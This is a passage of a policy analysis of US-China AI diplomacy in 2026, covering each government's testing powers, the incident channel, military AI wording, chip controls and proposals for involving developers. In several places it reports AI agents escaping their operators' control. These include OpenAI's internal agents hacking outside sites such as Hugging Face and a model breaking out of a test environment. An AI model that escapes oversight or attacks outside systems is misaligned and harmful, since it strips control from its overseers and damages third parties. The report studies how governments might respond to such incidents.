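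Other Chinese agencies are also involved with the companies. The police supervise corporate network security, the economic planning commission has played a part in cases where AI firms restructured overseas, and the armed forces run groups that look for useful commercial technology. None of them has both authority over frontier models and the ability to test them. The foreign ministry, which represents China in AI talks, cannot give orders to these agencies.

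Chinese companies do not always do what officials want. When the National Data Administration began to survey the data that companies hold, firms that considered their data too valuable to share reportedly resisted.

China has capable testers, but they work in separate institutes. Shanghai AI Lab has published a framework for managing frontier risks. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also has specialists, although American sanctions would make its participation in talks awkward. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which foreigners sometimes take for CAISI's counterpart, is a network of such institutes and does no testing itself. According to the Asia Society, it has good relations with the leading Chinese developers, but its members don't seem to work as closely inside those companies as CAISI's testers do inside American ones.

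China's national cybersecurity standards committee revised its safety framework in September 2025 to cover nuclear, biological and chemical misuse and loss of control, and to include a system for grading risks. In November 2026 Beijing promised AI legislation and safety standards. A law could close much of the gap if it gave one body the power to test models and stop their release, and if it covered models that companies use only internally. It would change much less if it mainly tightened the registration of public services.

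### What each government could deliver

The two governments could promise each other that their developers will test models before release, report serious accidents, or hold back models above some level of danger. To keep such a promise, each government would need legal power over its developers, enough technical knowledge to apply the terms, and a way to check whether the companies had complied.

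| Promise | | Legal power | Technical knowledge | Ability to verify compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | United States | Mostly voluntary agreements | Strong at CAISI, the NSA and the nuclear agency, but dependent on access | Good for models that companies submit |
| | China | Compulsory assessment for public services | Spread over several institutes | Good for registered services, doubtful for internal models |
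| Incident reporting | United States | No duty under the June order or the accord | Mostly inside companies | Weak unless auditors or staff speak up |
| | China | Regulator and police could probably demand reports | Mostly inside companies | Possible through inspections of company networks, but untested for AI |
| Limits on release | United States | Fast but legally uncertain export controls | Dependent on company tests to set the limit | Good for public releases, poor for internal use |
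| | China | Refusal of registration, Party pressure | No single body to set the limit | Good for public releases, poor for internal use |

Washington could honestly promise to test the models that companies hand over, but not to test every frontier model before release, because a company may decline or give officials only a few days. In practice few large developers would refuse, since the June order against Anthropic showed what the government might do to them. But fear of a legally uncertain order is a poor basis for an international promise, especially one that a later president would inherit. Beijing could make testing compulsory more easily, but it would first have to decide who would do the testing and add checks for dangerous capabilities to a review that has focused on content.

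Incident reporting is harder for both governments to promise. When a model breaks out of a test environment, the company's engineers may take weeks to work out what happened. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta made their cases public, so voluntary disclosure sometimes works, but outsiders can't know how many cases companies kept to themselves. A company that expects a report to lead to a shutdown like the one in June has good reason to describe an accident as minor, and a Chinese company facing the police would have at least as much. Either government could promise to pass on what it learns, but before promising to learn everything important, it would need a law and probably some protection for companies that report promptly.

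Limits on release are the easiest promises for a rival to check. Anyone can see whether a company is selling a model or has published its parameters, and a foreign government can try the model itself. Both governments also have some means of enforcing these limits. But an American limit that lasted for years would probably need an act of Congress, because export controls were written for foreign access and the Commerce Department has already stretched their scope. China could refuse to register a service, but a single developer could permanently break the promise by publishing a model's parameters too early.

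A limit on release would also leave companies free to use the same models internally, where the accidents of 2026 began. Checking internal use would mean letting someone examine the models. Chinese researchers argue that nobody can assess a model's safety without access to it, and people in Washington tend to hear this as a request for American technology. Beijing has doubts about American evaluators because it sees the leading developers' close cooperation with Washington as a sign that these companies are becoming part of the American security state. For now, each government would have to take the other's word about what its companies do before release, and neither can yet be sure that its own companies have told it everything.

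## The government talks of 2026 and what they agreed

In 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up an incident channel, a standing line on which one government can warn the other of a serious AI incident. Treasury Secretary Bessent, who leads the dialogue for the United States, says the two presidents also agreed on a principle for military AI. In the texts they published that year, the governments made no promises to each other about how their AI companies would behave.

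### From Beijing in May to Washington in September

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May, including guardrails, meaning limits on how developers or governments build, test, release or use it. China announced afterwards that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), begins with the agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" and adds that Trump would receive Xi in Washington in the autumn. In September, Stan (2026) pointed out in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the presidents had signed nothing and that the chips Washington had licensed for sale to China had still not shipped.

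Contact continued on 30 July, when Vice Premier He Lifeng, who leads China's trade talks with the United States, spoke by video to Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. The Chinese side expressed "serious concerns" about new American trade restrictions, according to Global Times' *Chinese vice premier holds candid, in-depth, constructive exchange in video call* (2026). The published summary of the call does not mention AI, although OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July that their internal models had hacked outside sites.

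Bessent and He met in Manhattan on Sunday 20 September, at the start of a new round of trade consultations. Stanciuc (2026) reported the next day, in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, that Bessent had proposed that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents, and that the negotiators had kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal, but Bessent was already telling CNBC that the two sides had agreed on a formal AI dialogue with an emergency line, and that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. Bessent also called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026).

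Chinese officials were slower to confirm this. A Xinhua notice, published by China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), acknowledged the AI discussions. On 24 September a commerce ministry spokesman said the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). He was counting only talks under that mechanism, so he left out the 2024 meeting in Geneva. The remarks Global Times published did not mention an incident channel, which China confirmed on 26 September, after Xi's state visit had ended.

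Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. On 24 September he told Trump that the two sides could continue their AI dialogue and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that Beijing called dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for advancing AI a few days later.

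### Two texts of one agreement

Each government published its own list of results from the state visit. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and ChinaTechNews.com reproduces the document's passage on AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh of eight items.

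| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its subject | Risks and benefits "related to SI" | Risks and benefits "related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
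| Incident channel | They "agreed to establish" one for "SI incidents" | They "agree to establish" one for "AI incidents" |

The sentences match so closely that officials almost certainly drafted them together. The most visible difference is the name of the technology. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). But the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout, and Chinese officials kept using that term. If Beijing agreed to anything about the name, it was probably to let each side use its own.

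Because the Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, the two texts cover the same technology. But elsewhere "superintelligence" usually means AI far beyond human ability, and the Chinese translation has the same ordinary meaning. An official in Beijing who took the American text literally could think that a mishap with an everyday AI agent did not count as an "SI incident". Neither text includes the one-sentence definition that would prevent this misreading.

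An exchange in mid-November would have met the Chinese deadline, and also the American one if "by November" includes the month itself, while an exchange in October would have met only the American one. *China announces 10 outcomes from latest trade talks with US* (Li, 2026) reports a third version, "before the end of November", which China's commerce ministry gave on 28 September. Nobody seems to have disputed the wording, and on any reading the deadline had passed by the end of 30 November.

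Both governments treated the dialogue as under way, since the commerce ministry counted the New York talks as its first session. But the channel was only a plan, and on 10 November Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement named who would staff it or explained what should happen after an alert. Berkowitz had found in September that nobody had said which incidents were serious enough to report.

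The September passages on AI also set no limits on models, require no testing and do not mention companies. The Chinese list includes a memorandum on crisis communication that the two armed forces are to conclude "as soon as possible", but does not connect it to the AI item.

### Shenzhen and the missing November round

In a speech on 10 November to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a private American organisation, Bessent set out what he expected from the next meeting. He said Trump's trip to Shenzhen the following week would advance the new dialogue. The dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted to discuss practices for testing models and ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He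 added that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China.

China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. According to the summary of his remarks in Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), he called for cooperation in trade, science and technology and for careful handling of disagreements. The summary includes no response to Bessent's proposals on AI.

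Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xinhua reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) that Xi called for more communication and coordination against the security risks of AI. Trump proposed more cooperation in "farm products, energy and super intelligence". They agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but Xinhua did not say whether it would cover AI.

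Trump told NBC afterwards that he and Xi had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, a phrase that does not appear in Xinhua's account. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), he said both men were very interested in superintelligence but had not gone into a specific definition. In September Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that he also rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, while Xi called for cooperation on safety.

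These positions can be compatible, because a president may want to agree on a few limits with one rival without wanting a global regulator. But the limits were undefined, so developers could not tell from Trump's remark whether they would have to change anything.

The governments had also promised a November session of the AI dialogue, but it is doubtful that they held one. On 24 November, a picture caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next session as planned for that month, and neither government appears to have announced a separate session by 5 December. Bessent had named Shenzhen as the location, so officials may have talked there and counted that as the November session. But China's commerce ministry had announced the September session within days, and Xinhua's report from Shenzhen mentions no such session. More likely, the session was delayed or was too minor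 to announce.

The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters expected them to address tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce there (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). No AI agreement for Miami seems to have been announced.

### What they agreed about military AI

On 20 November, after returning from Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and he listed this among the trip's main achievements. His wording changed during the interview, and neither version matches what Xinhua reported or what both governments published after the Lima meeting in 2024.

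| Statement | Wording | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Both governments, Lima, 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Nuclear weapons |
| Bessent on Shenzhen, 2026 | Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Every military decision |
| Bessent, later in the same sentence | AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" | Major actions |
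| Xi in Shenzhen, according to Xinhua | "ensure that AI always remains under human control" | All AI, with no mention of armed forces |

The difference between "any" and "major" matters in practice. Many warships carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles without waiting for an order, because a sailor would be too slow. Letting AI run such a gun would break a rule that required a human in every military decision, but probably not a rule about major actions. Bessent probably meant the narrower rule, since he ended by saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". That rule would still let a general start an operation and leave an AI system to pick the targets for the next week.

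"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control". If an AI system recommends 200 targets in an hour and an officer has to approve each one, the officer has 18 seconds per target, which is hardly enough to find a mistake. The officer is involved in every decision, but the machine makes most of them. The Lima statement left "control" undefined too, but it at least described a decision that presidents expect to make themselves.

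Xinhua's account is compatible with the understanding Bessent described but does not confirm it. Xi said, in a sentence about security risks in general, that the two countries should keep AI under human control, and Xinhua presented this as his proposal rather than as something Trump had accepted. After Lima both governments published the same words, but this time the specific claim comes from one side, in a television interview. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that a week later neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

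Beijing may have agreed during the talks but preferred not to publish anything about its armed forces. Or Bessent may have heard a general remark about human control and given it a more military meaning than Xi intended. Until a Chinese official repeats the point, the Lima statement remains the only commitment on military AI that both governments have confirmed in the same words. The Shenzhen understanding would be wider than the Lima statement because it extends to conventional war.

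### What each government wants

Bessent told CNBC in September that he wanted the two governments to develop a common view of the main AI risks. He saw these as AI agents that escape control and non-state actors who use AI for attacks, particularly cyberattacks. Both also threaten China, so they are sensible places to look for agreement.

Bessent was less willing to hold the American government responsible for its companies. After OpenAI's agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI tools, he said that responsibility lay with OpenAI's management and that the laboratories could slow down whenever they chose. But the same month he ruled out a national pause. A company that slows down alone would lose ground to its American competitors as well as to the Chinese, so few are likely to do it.

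Washington also wants to stay ahead. Berkowitz notes that Trump has described beating China as what matters most in AI. After Shenzhen, Bessent called the American technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. This makes cooperation against hackers harder. If the hackers are using a Chinese open-weight model, Washington would naturally ask Beijing to restrain Chinese developers, but in September Washington offered no matching limit on American ones.

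China has complained most consistently about American restrictions, which it raised in Geneva in 2024 and again on the July call. Two days after Bessent's speech, the China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) accused Washington of urging cooperation on AI while blocking high-technology exports to China. The editorial supported dialogue to prevent misuse, but asked the United States not to politicize technical questions or form blocs against China.

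Beijing also wants the United States to treat it as an equal. In May the White House described the new relationship as resting on "fairness and reciprocity". The Chinese text of September uses "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", and both Xie and Xi used the longer version in November. Talks in which Americans explain safety to Chinese officials would therefore be unattractive to Beijing, however good the explanation.

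China appears to care about the dangers of AI as well as chips and status. In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. In 2024, Chinese officials had reportedly found such risks rather abstract. The essay does not commit the government to anything, and what Beijing would give up to reduce the danger remains unclear. But Party editors would be unlikely to print such a warning if the leadership thought the subject was an American trick.

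In September, after prominent people in the industry called for limits on AI, Trump described fears of catastrophe as a "sick conspiracy" to help China. The Chinese leadership and state-backed media called the industry warnings "fearmongering" meant to help the United States, according to ChinaTechNews.com. Each side suspected that a slowdown would mainly benefit the other. They still agreed to talk, but that suspicion helps to explain why they agreed on warnings before limits.

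### What follows from putting trade officials in charge

Diplomats and national security staff led the 2024 talks in Geneva, but the 2026 AI dialogue is part of the trade consultations. According to Li, China's commerce ministry says that He and Bessent set it up in their role as the two countries' lead trade negotiators. They also oversee a new Board of Trade and a similar board for investment. The Board of Trade is working on tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction.

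This arrangement lets the two governments discuss AI without organising separate talks. Nobody organised a second round of those after Geneva, but the trade teams have now met for eight rounds, and both governments want tariff relief. As a vice premier, He Lifeng outranks the ministers whose departments deal with AI companies, though he would still need the internet regulator's cooperation. Bessent already talks to the American developers about their releases.

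However, neither man's department tests advanced models. On the American side, an exchange on testing would need people from CAISI, the NSA and the nuclear weapons agency, and no public statement names them as members of the dialogue. The two men also have no command over the armed forces, which are responsible for the military crisis memorandum. It is a little strange, then, that the only detailed account of an understanding on military AI comes from the Treasury secretary.

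Trade negotiators are used to exchanging concessions of similar value, such as one tariff cut for another. That habit suits limits on AI better than it suits warnings. A government that learns of a runaway AI agent should warn the other side at once, even if it has received nothing from them recently. Officials who treat warnings as concessions may hold one back until they get something in return.

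A trade dispute could also stop the AI talks. The two governments have extended their tariff truce only to 10 January 2027. Beijing dropped its round of the unofficial nuclear talks in 2018, and military talks in 2022, over unrelated disputes. An AI dialogue would be easy to drop in the same way, since it shares its leaders and calendar with the tariff talks. Wang Yong of Peking University, quoted by Li, calls the September results "staged, partial results" and expects export controls, advanced chips and rare earths to remain very hard to settle.

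Keeping the dialogue with the trade officials was still probably the better choice for 2026, because the realistic alternative was a single meeting with no follow-up, as in Geneva. That choice will look worse if the tariff talks collapse. The governments could reduce that risk by giving the incident channel its own staff, who would keep responding during a trade dispute.

### The chip restrictions of 16 November

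Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department again tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures extend to chips in data centres outside China where Chinese customers can rent computing power.

Renting chips abroad had been a way around the earlier controls. A Chinese developer can send its data to a data centre in another country, train a model there and bring home the finished parameters, without any chip entering China. Bessent said after Shenzhen that Washington had now "curtailed" this remote access.

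Chinese companies can still buy one fairly powerful chip, Nvidia's H200, if the seller has a licence. Bessent reported "a paucity of orders" for it and attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips, though he thought China was probably many years behind. If he is right about the orders, the limits on renting may hurt Chinese developers more than the licensing rules do, because the chips they rent abroad can be newer than any they are allowed to buy at home.

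For the AI dialogue, the timing confirmed the complaint that *China Daily* had made four days earlier. American officials see the controls as a security measure, since fewer chips should slow progress on Chinese models that could attack American networks. Chinese officials can reasonably see them as proof that Washington wants China to stay behind, and that its talk of shared risks serves this aim. Explaining the motive for the controls will not resolve this disagreement, because they are meant to slow China down.

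The restrictions also make it harder for Beijing to know what Bessent can offer. The Commerce Department controls chip exports, and Bessent had said that he and Commerce Secretary Lutnick differed on the subject. After Shenzhen, he played down their differences, saying that officials were all committed to following Trump's instructions. A Chinese negotiator who wanted fewer chip restrictions in return for, for example, rules on open-weight models would therefore be bargaining with someone who does not run the controls.

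Beijing went ahead with the summit anyway. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump and Xi held hands and briefly hugged, and that both said relations should stay stable, even though the dispute over chips continued. Xi asked for more coordination on AI risks in the same week that Washington restricted China's computing power. So the chip dispute has not prevented talks about accidents and misuse. It is a much greater obstacle to limits on capability, because a country that already feels held back has little reason to accept a second restraint.

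### Are the talks worth having for the United States?

The security argument for the talks holds even if Washington distrusts Beijing. Suppose an agent belonging to a Chinese company escapes its operators and breaks into an American hospital's computers. American investigators trace the intrusion to China and must decide whether the Chinese state is responsible. A prompt message from Beijing would give them another explanation to check and might include technical details that help the hospital, though it would not settle the question. China would have the same interest in a warning about an American agent. Washington has also given up very little for the prospect of such messages. It kept export controls out of the September talks and tightened them in November, and the dialogue continued.

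Beijing may not know what has happened inside a Chinese company, or may decide to say nothing, and American officials might then take its silence as a sign that all is well. China might also later demand chips in return for cooperation on safety, a bargain that the trade setting makes easy to propose. These risks are good reasons for the United States to keep its own means of detecting attacks and to refuse such a bargain. They are weaker reasons for refusing warnings, because an occasional true warning is useful even to a government that never relies on getting one.

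It is easier to argue that the talks have achieved little. The presidents met three times in about six months. The first meeting produced no signed agreement on AI, and the second produced a plan for a channel and a date for more talks. After the third, Trump mentioned guardrails without defining them, and Bessent mentioned a military rule that China has not confirmed. There seems to be no record of the November session. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) had already reported that the Washington summit produced no major breakthroughs.

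The analysts in the CBS report nonetheless thought the September steps were important, because they created working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade similarly told Global Times that the dialogue would be a useful place to talk through differences. Comparison with the 2024 Geneva talks supports this view to some extent. Those talks produced two incompatible accounts and no plan, while the September talks produced nearly identical texts, a named official in charge on each side and a decision to build something. But working groups help only if they meet, and the official nuclear dialogue agreed in 2006 led to a single seminar.

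If the dialogue continues, it will need a more demanding subject than the exchange of views. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The subject would then shift from what officials tell each other to what companies do, and Bessent and He would need the developers' help to get far with it.

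## How companies could be joined to the official talks

American technology executives attended the presidential summits and dinners of 2026, but no public account shows that they or their staff took part in the AI talks. Bessent and He cannot settle much about testing without knowing what developers do. They could learn this through briefings, company seats in the delegation, a parallel Track 1.5 meeting or a separate meeting of companies.

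### Executives at dinner, officials at the talks

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Apple's Tim Cook were in Beijing with Trump in May, when AI safety was on the agenda, according to Stan. Many more executives came to the White House dinner for Xi on 24 September. ABC News' *Who was invited to China state dinner* (2026) lists Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk. Musk, Huang, Cook and Lisa Su of the chip company AMD sat at Trump's table, according to The News International's *Inside Trump's Xi dinner* (2026). He Lifeng and Cai Qi were among the Chinese guests.

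Several Chinese executives also travelled to Washington that week, but The Straits Times' *Tech titans mingle with Trump and Xi at state dinner* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether they had been invited to the dinner. Anthropic's Dario Amodei missed the dinner, according to Talk 650 KSTE's *Anthropic CEO Meets With Trump After Missing State Dinner* (2026). Mion's *Trump hosting Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei for private White House dinner* (2026) reported that he was due to dine privately with Trump at the White House three days later.

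The AI talks of 20 September took place at JPMorgan Chase's Manhattan headquarters, but *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) names only Bessent, He and Greer as participants. The Chinese commerce ministry's remarks in Global Times do not mention companies either. Neither government seems to have published a full list of participants, so a company adviser could have attended without anyone reporting it.

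In public, American developers have mostly asked governments for rules. On 23 September, Amodei and Altman told the UN Security Council that AI had become a threat to global security, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Amodei wanted to start with agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify each other's promises, followed by a global alert system. Altman asked for fast, shared incident reporting. In Roytburg's account, neither asked for a seat in the talks with China. Zuckerberg took a different view in an interview that week, so no single executive could have spoken for the American industry.

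Chinese support for including companies appears in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025), a joint statement by American and Chinese former officials, academics and industry figures who met in Beijing. The Chinese group included people from semiconductor and electronics trade associations. Both groups wanted AI companies to join such dialogues because they feared that "government-only dialogues" would lose touch with the industry. The statement does not establish whether DeepSeek or Alibaba would want to take part.

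### Four ways to involve them

| Arrangement | Who speaks to the other side | Who clears the information | Who can commit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing beforehand | Officials | The company, then its government | Each government | Officials cannot answer detailed questions |
| Company experts in the delegation | Officials, and experts when the head of delegation calls on them | The government, with the company's consent | Each government | Vetting, and complaints from companies left out |
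| Parallel Track 1.5 meeting | Company staff, testers and officials in a private capacity | Each company and its government, before anyone exchanges papers | Nobody at the meeting; governments decide later | Time, and a second set of meetings |
| Meeting of companies on technical standards | Company engineers | Company lawyers and export control staff | Each company, for itself only | Legal risk, and no authority over absent companies |

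**Companies could brief officials before the talks.** Singer (2026) supports this in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*. He wants Washington to work closely with frontier developers so that officials do not accidentally reveal trade secrets or national security information, but to remember that the companies have their own interests. Kimmel would consult a wider group through public comment, as Washington did for the Board of Trade after the May summit. He would ask, among other things, which safety practices the industry already supports that both governments might endorse.

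CAISI could send developers a list of questions some weeks before a round. Each company would mark which of its answers officials may repeat. China could do much the same, since its foreign ministry already depends heavily on outside experts, according to the Asia Society. But if a Chinese tester asks a follow-up question, the American official may have to take it home and bring the answer to the next round, months later.

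**Experts in the delegation.** MacCarthy and Schonander quote the industry analyst Paul Triolo, who says that senior political figures help only if both sides also bring "real cyber, AI, intelligence, and lab-level expertise". MacCarthy and Schonander agree that this expertise is needed but would draw it from government agencies. The National Committee's statement also calls for more technical experts on government delegations.

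A company employee in the delegation could answer the tester's question on the spot. But that employee would also hear what Chinese developers plan to do and bring that knowledge back to work, so the other American companies would reasonably object. Godek and Elmgren's proposal to put industry representatives in subgroups would limit this problem, because each expert would hear only part of the discussion.

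**A parallel Track 1.5 meeting.** The National Committee's statement calls for a formal link between unofficial and official talks, with Track 2 leading to Track 1.5 and then to Track 1. For the next generation of mobile networks, it suggests that Track 2 participants write a "technical menu" from which official negotiators can choose. Kimmel wants officials to get closer to the existing unofficial AI dialogues. The research group Concordia AI counts 12 of these between China and the West.

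The parallel meeting would take place in the same city and week as the official one, answer a written question from the officials and report back to them. Beijing used the old nuclear dialogue as a reason not to hold official talks. The parallel meeting would avoid this problem, because a meeting whose only task is to answer officials' questions is hard to present as a substitute for official talks.

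**Companies on their own.** The same statement proposes a separate discussion of commercial AI, covering how models work together and best commercial practices for safety. It also proposes a dialogue, free from "bilateral pressures", in which leading laboratories and safety experts would discuss loss of control. Such meetings could continue when the governments quarrel. The company talks in Geneva in 2023 are the nearest precedent, but no major Chinese developer attended.

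At the October event that China Daily covered, Kyle Chan of Brookings gave a likely reason for such absences. He argued that official dialogue matters because it gives Chinese participants a "green light from the top". Without that approval, a Chinese developer risks a great deal by meeting American competitors and has little to gain.

The Asia Society does not choose among these arrangements. It says any agreement will need a mechanism for input from CAISI, China's network of safety institutes, the developers and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for American and other Western developers. A briefing could collect this input, but only a parallel meeting would let the two countries' specialists question each other while leaving decisions to their governments.

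### A shared minimum for cyber testing

Suppose Bessent and He want a shared minimum for how developers test a model's hacking ability before releasing it. Hacking is a better subject than most, according to a small survey by Kimmel. Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had negotiated with China to rate 12 possible topics. They gave only two a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk and using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. Testing whether a model can find such flaws is closely related. The seven were Kimmel's professional contacts, so the result is only a rough guide.

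A parallel Track 1.5 meeting could handle the job like this:

1. Bessent and He put the question in writing. They rule out discussion of chips, access to models and the contents of actual tests.
2. Developers in each country write a draft, the Americans perhaps through the Frontier Model Forum and the Chinese through their network of safety institutes. Company lawyers take out release dates, prices and anything about unreleased models.
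3. Each government checks its own companies' draft for secrets and for technology under export control.
4. Engineers, testers and officials in a private capacity compare the drafts and write a single text in both languages. They attach a list of the points on which they still disagree and say which companies took which position.
5. Officials take the text home, where the agencies responsible for testing and security accept, change or reject it.
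6. If both governments accept it, each announces what it will ask of its own developers.

The text might require a company to test the model with its refusals switched off, on computers with no internet connection, and to have people outside the development team check the results. The company would have to report the results to its own government before releasing the model or publishing its parameters.

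Open-weight models would probably cause the first disagreement. American companies that sell closed models might want an extra test for open-weight models, measuring how well they can hack after being retrained to remove their safeguards. The test is sensible, but it would apply mainly to Chinese developers, who could reply that American companies got around Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release. The fairest solution is probably to test every model with its safeguards removed, however its developer plans to release it.

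The participants could not agree on a pass mark, because the American one is classified. The National Committee's statement suggests a way around this, which is to make the two countries' testing methods compatible instead of identical. Each country could keep its own secret set of 50 previously unknown software flaws and measure what share of them a model exploits in a day. If a developer's models went from 5 to 30 percent in a few months, specialists in both countries would understand that the models had become much better at exploiting flaws, even though a score of 30 percent in Beijing would not mean exactly the same as 30 percent in Washington.

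Translation also needs care because, according to the statement, the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Chinese officials could therefore interpret a requirement for "safety testing" as a rule about political content, so the drafters would have to name hacking each time they required such testing.

The governments would then announce their decisions in parallel, with neither making its own step depend on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander take this idea from Matt Sheehan. China's regulator could add the tests to its security assessment. Washington would probably ask companies to adopt them voluntarily, since Trump opposes strong regulation of AI and, according to BigGo Finance, said he "won't allow that".

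 If Washington rejected the text, American companies could still follow it, but nobody could call it an agreement between the two countries.

### Interests and legal limits

Companies that help write a rule can write it to suit themselves. Suppose the shared minimum included an outside audit that costs $2 million per model. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.02 percent of it on each audit, while a start-up with $10 million would spend 20 percent. The audit might be worth having, but the large company would have a reason to propose it even if a cheaper check worked just as well. Roytburg makes a similar point about Amodei's and Altman's proposals, which a few well-funded companies could meet most easily.

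Inviting their critics would help. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the Security Council that after OpenAI's models hacked his company, his team tried to defend itself with closed American models. The models' safeguards blocked the work, so the team used an open Chinese model instead. Drafters from OpenAI and Anthropic alone might have missed that problem or left it out. A proposal can also serve a company's interests and still be good, as with the chemical companies' request for wider inspections, which would have made cheating harder.

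Competition law poses a greater risk to companies that meet without their governments. American law bars competitors from agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let an engineers' society justify a ban on competitive bidding by appealing to public safety. Rivals who agreed to delay their models could face a similar case. Agreeing on a common test procedure is less risky, because each company still decides what to sell and when. American companies also have broad protection when they jointly petition their own government, and they can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object to a plan. China's anti-monopoly law also restricts agreements between competitors.

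Export controls apply even to meetings in Washington, because telling a foreign national about controlled technology can count as an export. Published information is generally exempt. In July, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, the US government still limited Anthropic's Mythos 5 to approved American users, so an engineer could not simply demonstrate it to Chinese colleagues. Some Chinese institutes are also on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need special licences to receive American technology. A 2022 exception lets companies share some less sensitive technology with listed organisations in standards work. It would help with a common test format, but probably not with the details of an advanced model.

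Accusations of distillation create a different problem. A developer needs a very large number of a model's answers to distil it. A meeting about test procedures would supply none, but a joint testing programme that gave Chinese engineers extended access to an American model might supply enough. The simplest protection is to keep access to models off the agenda, as MacCarthy and Schonander recommend. The political problem would remain, because Moonshot's engineers may not want to meet the companies whose models they allegedly copied. Kimmel accepts that distillation is a fair complaint, but not that it makes cooperation on safety hopeless.

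Chinese companies also have less freedom to disagree with their government. Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon's terms and stayed in business, and it is hard to imagine a Chinese developer doing the same with China's military. Americans should therefore assume that a Chinese engineer's position has official approval and that the engineer will report everything. This matters less for technical claims, because other engineers can run a test to check whether it works. Beijing has a similar worry about American developers.

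Finally, nobody elected these companies. Hospitals and banks would suffer from a bad rule on hacking, but they would have no seat at a meeting of developers. Kimmel's public comment process would give them some say before the talks, and the governments could publish the joint text before deciding on it, which would also show what each company had asked for. Because the companies are unelected, the final decision should stay with governments, although American voters have little control over what Beijing accepts and Chinese citizens have even less.

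### When a company becomes the dispute

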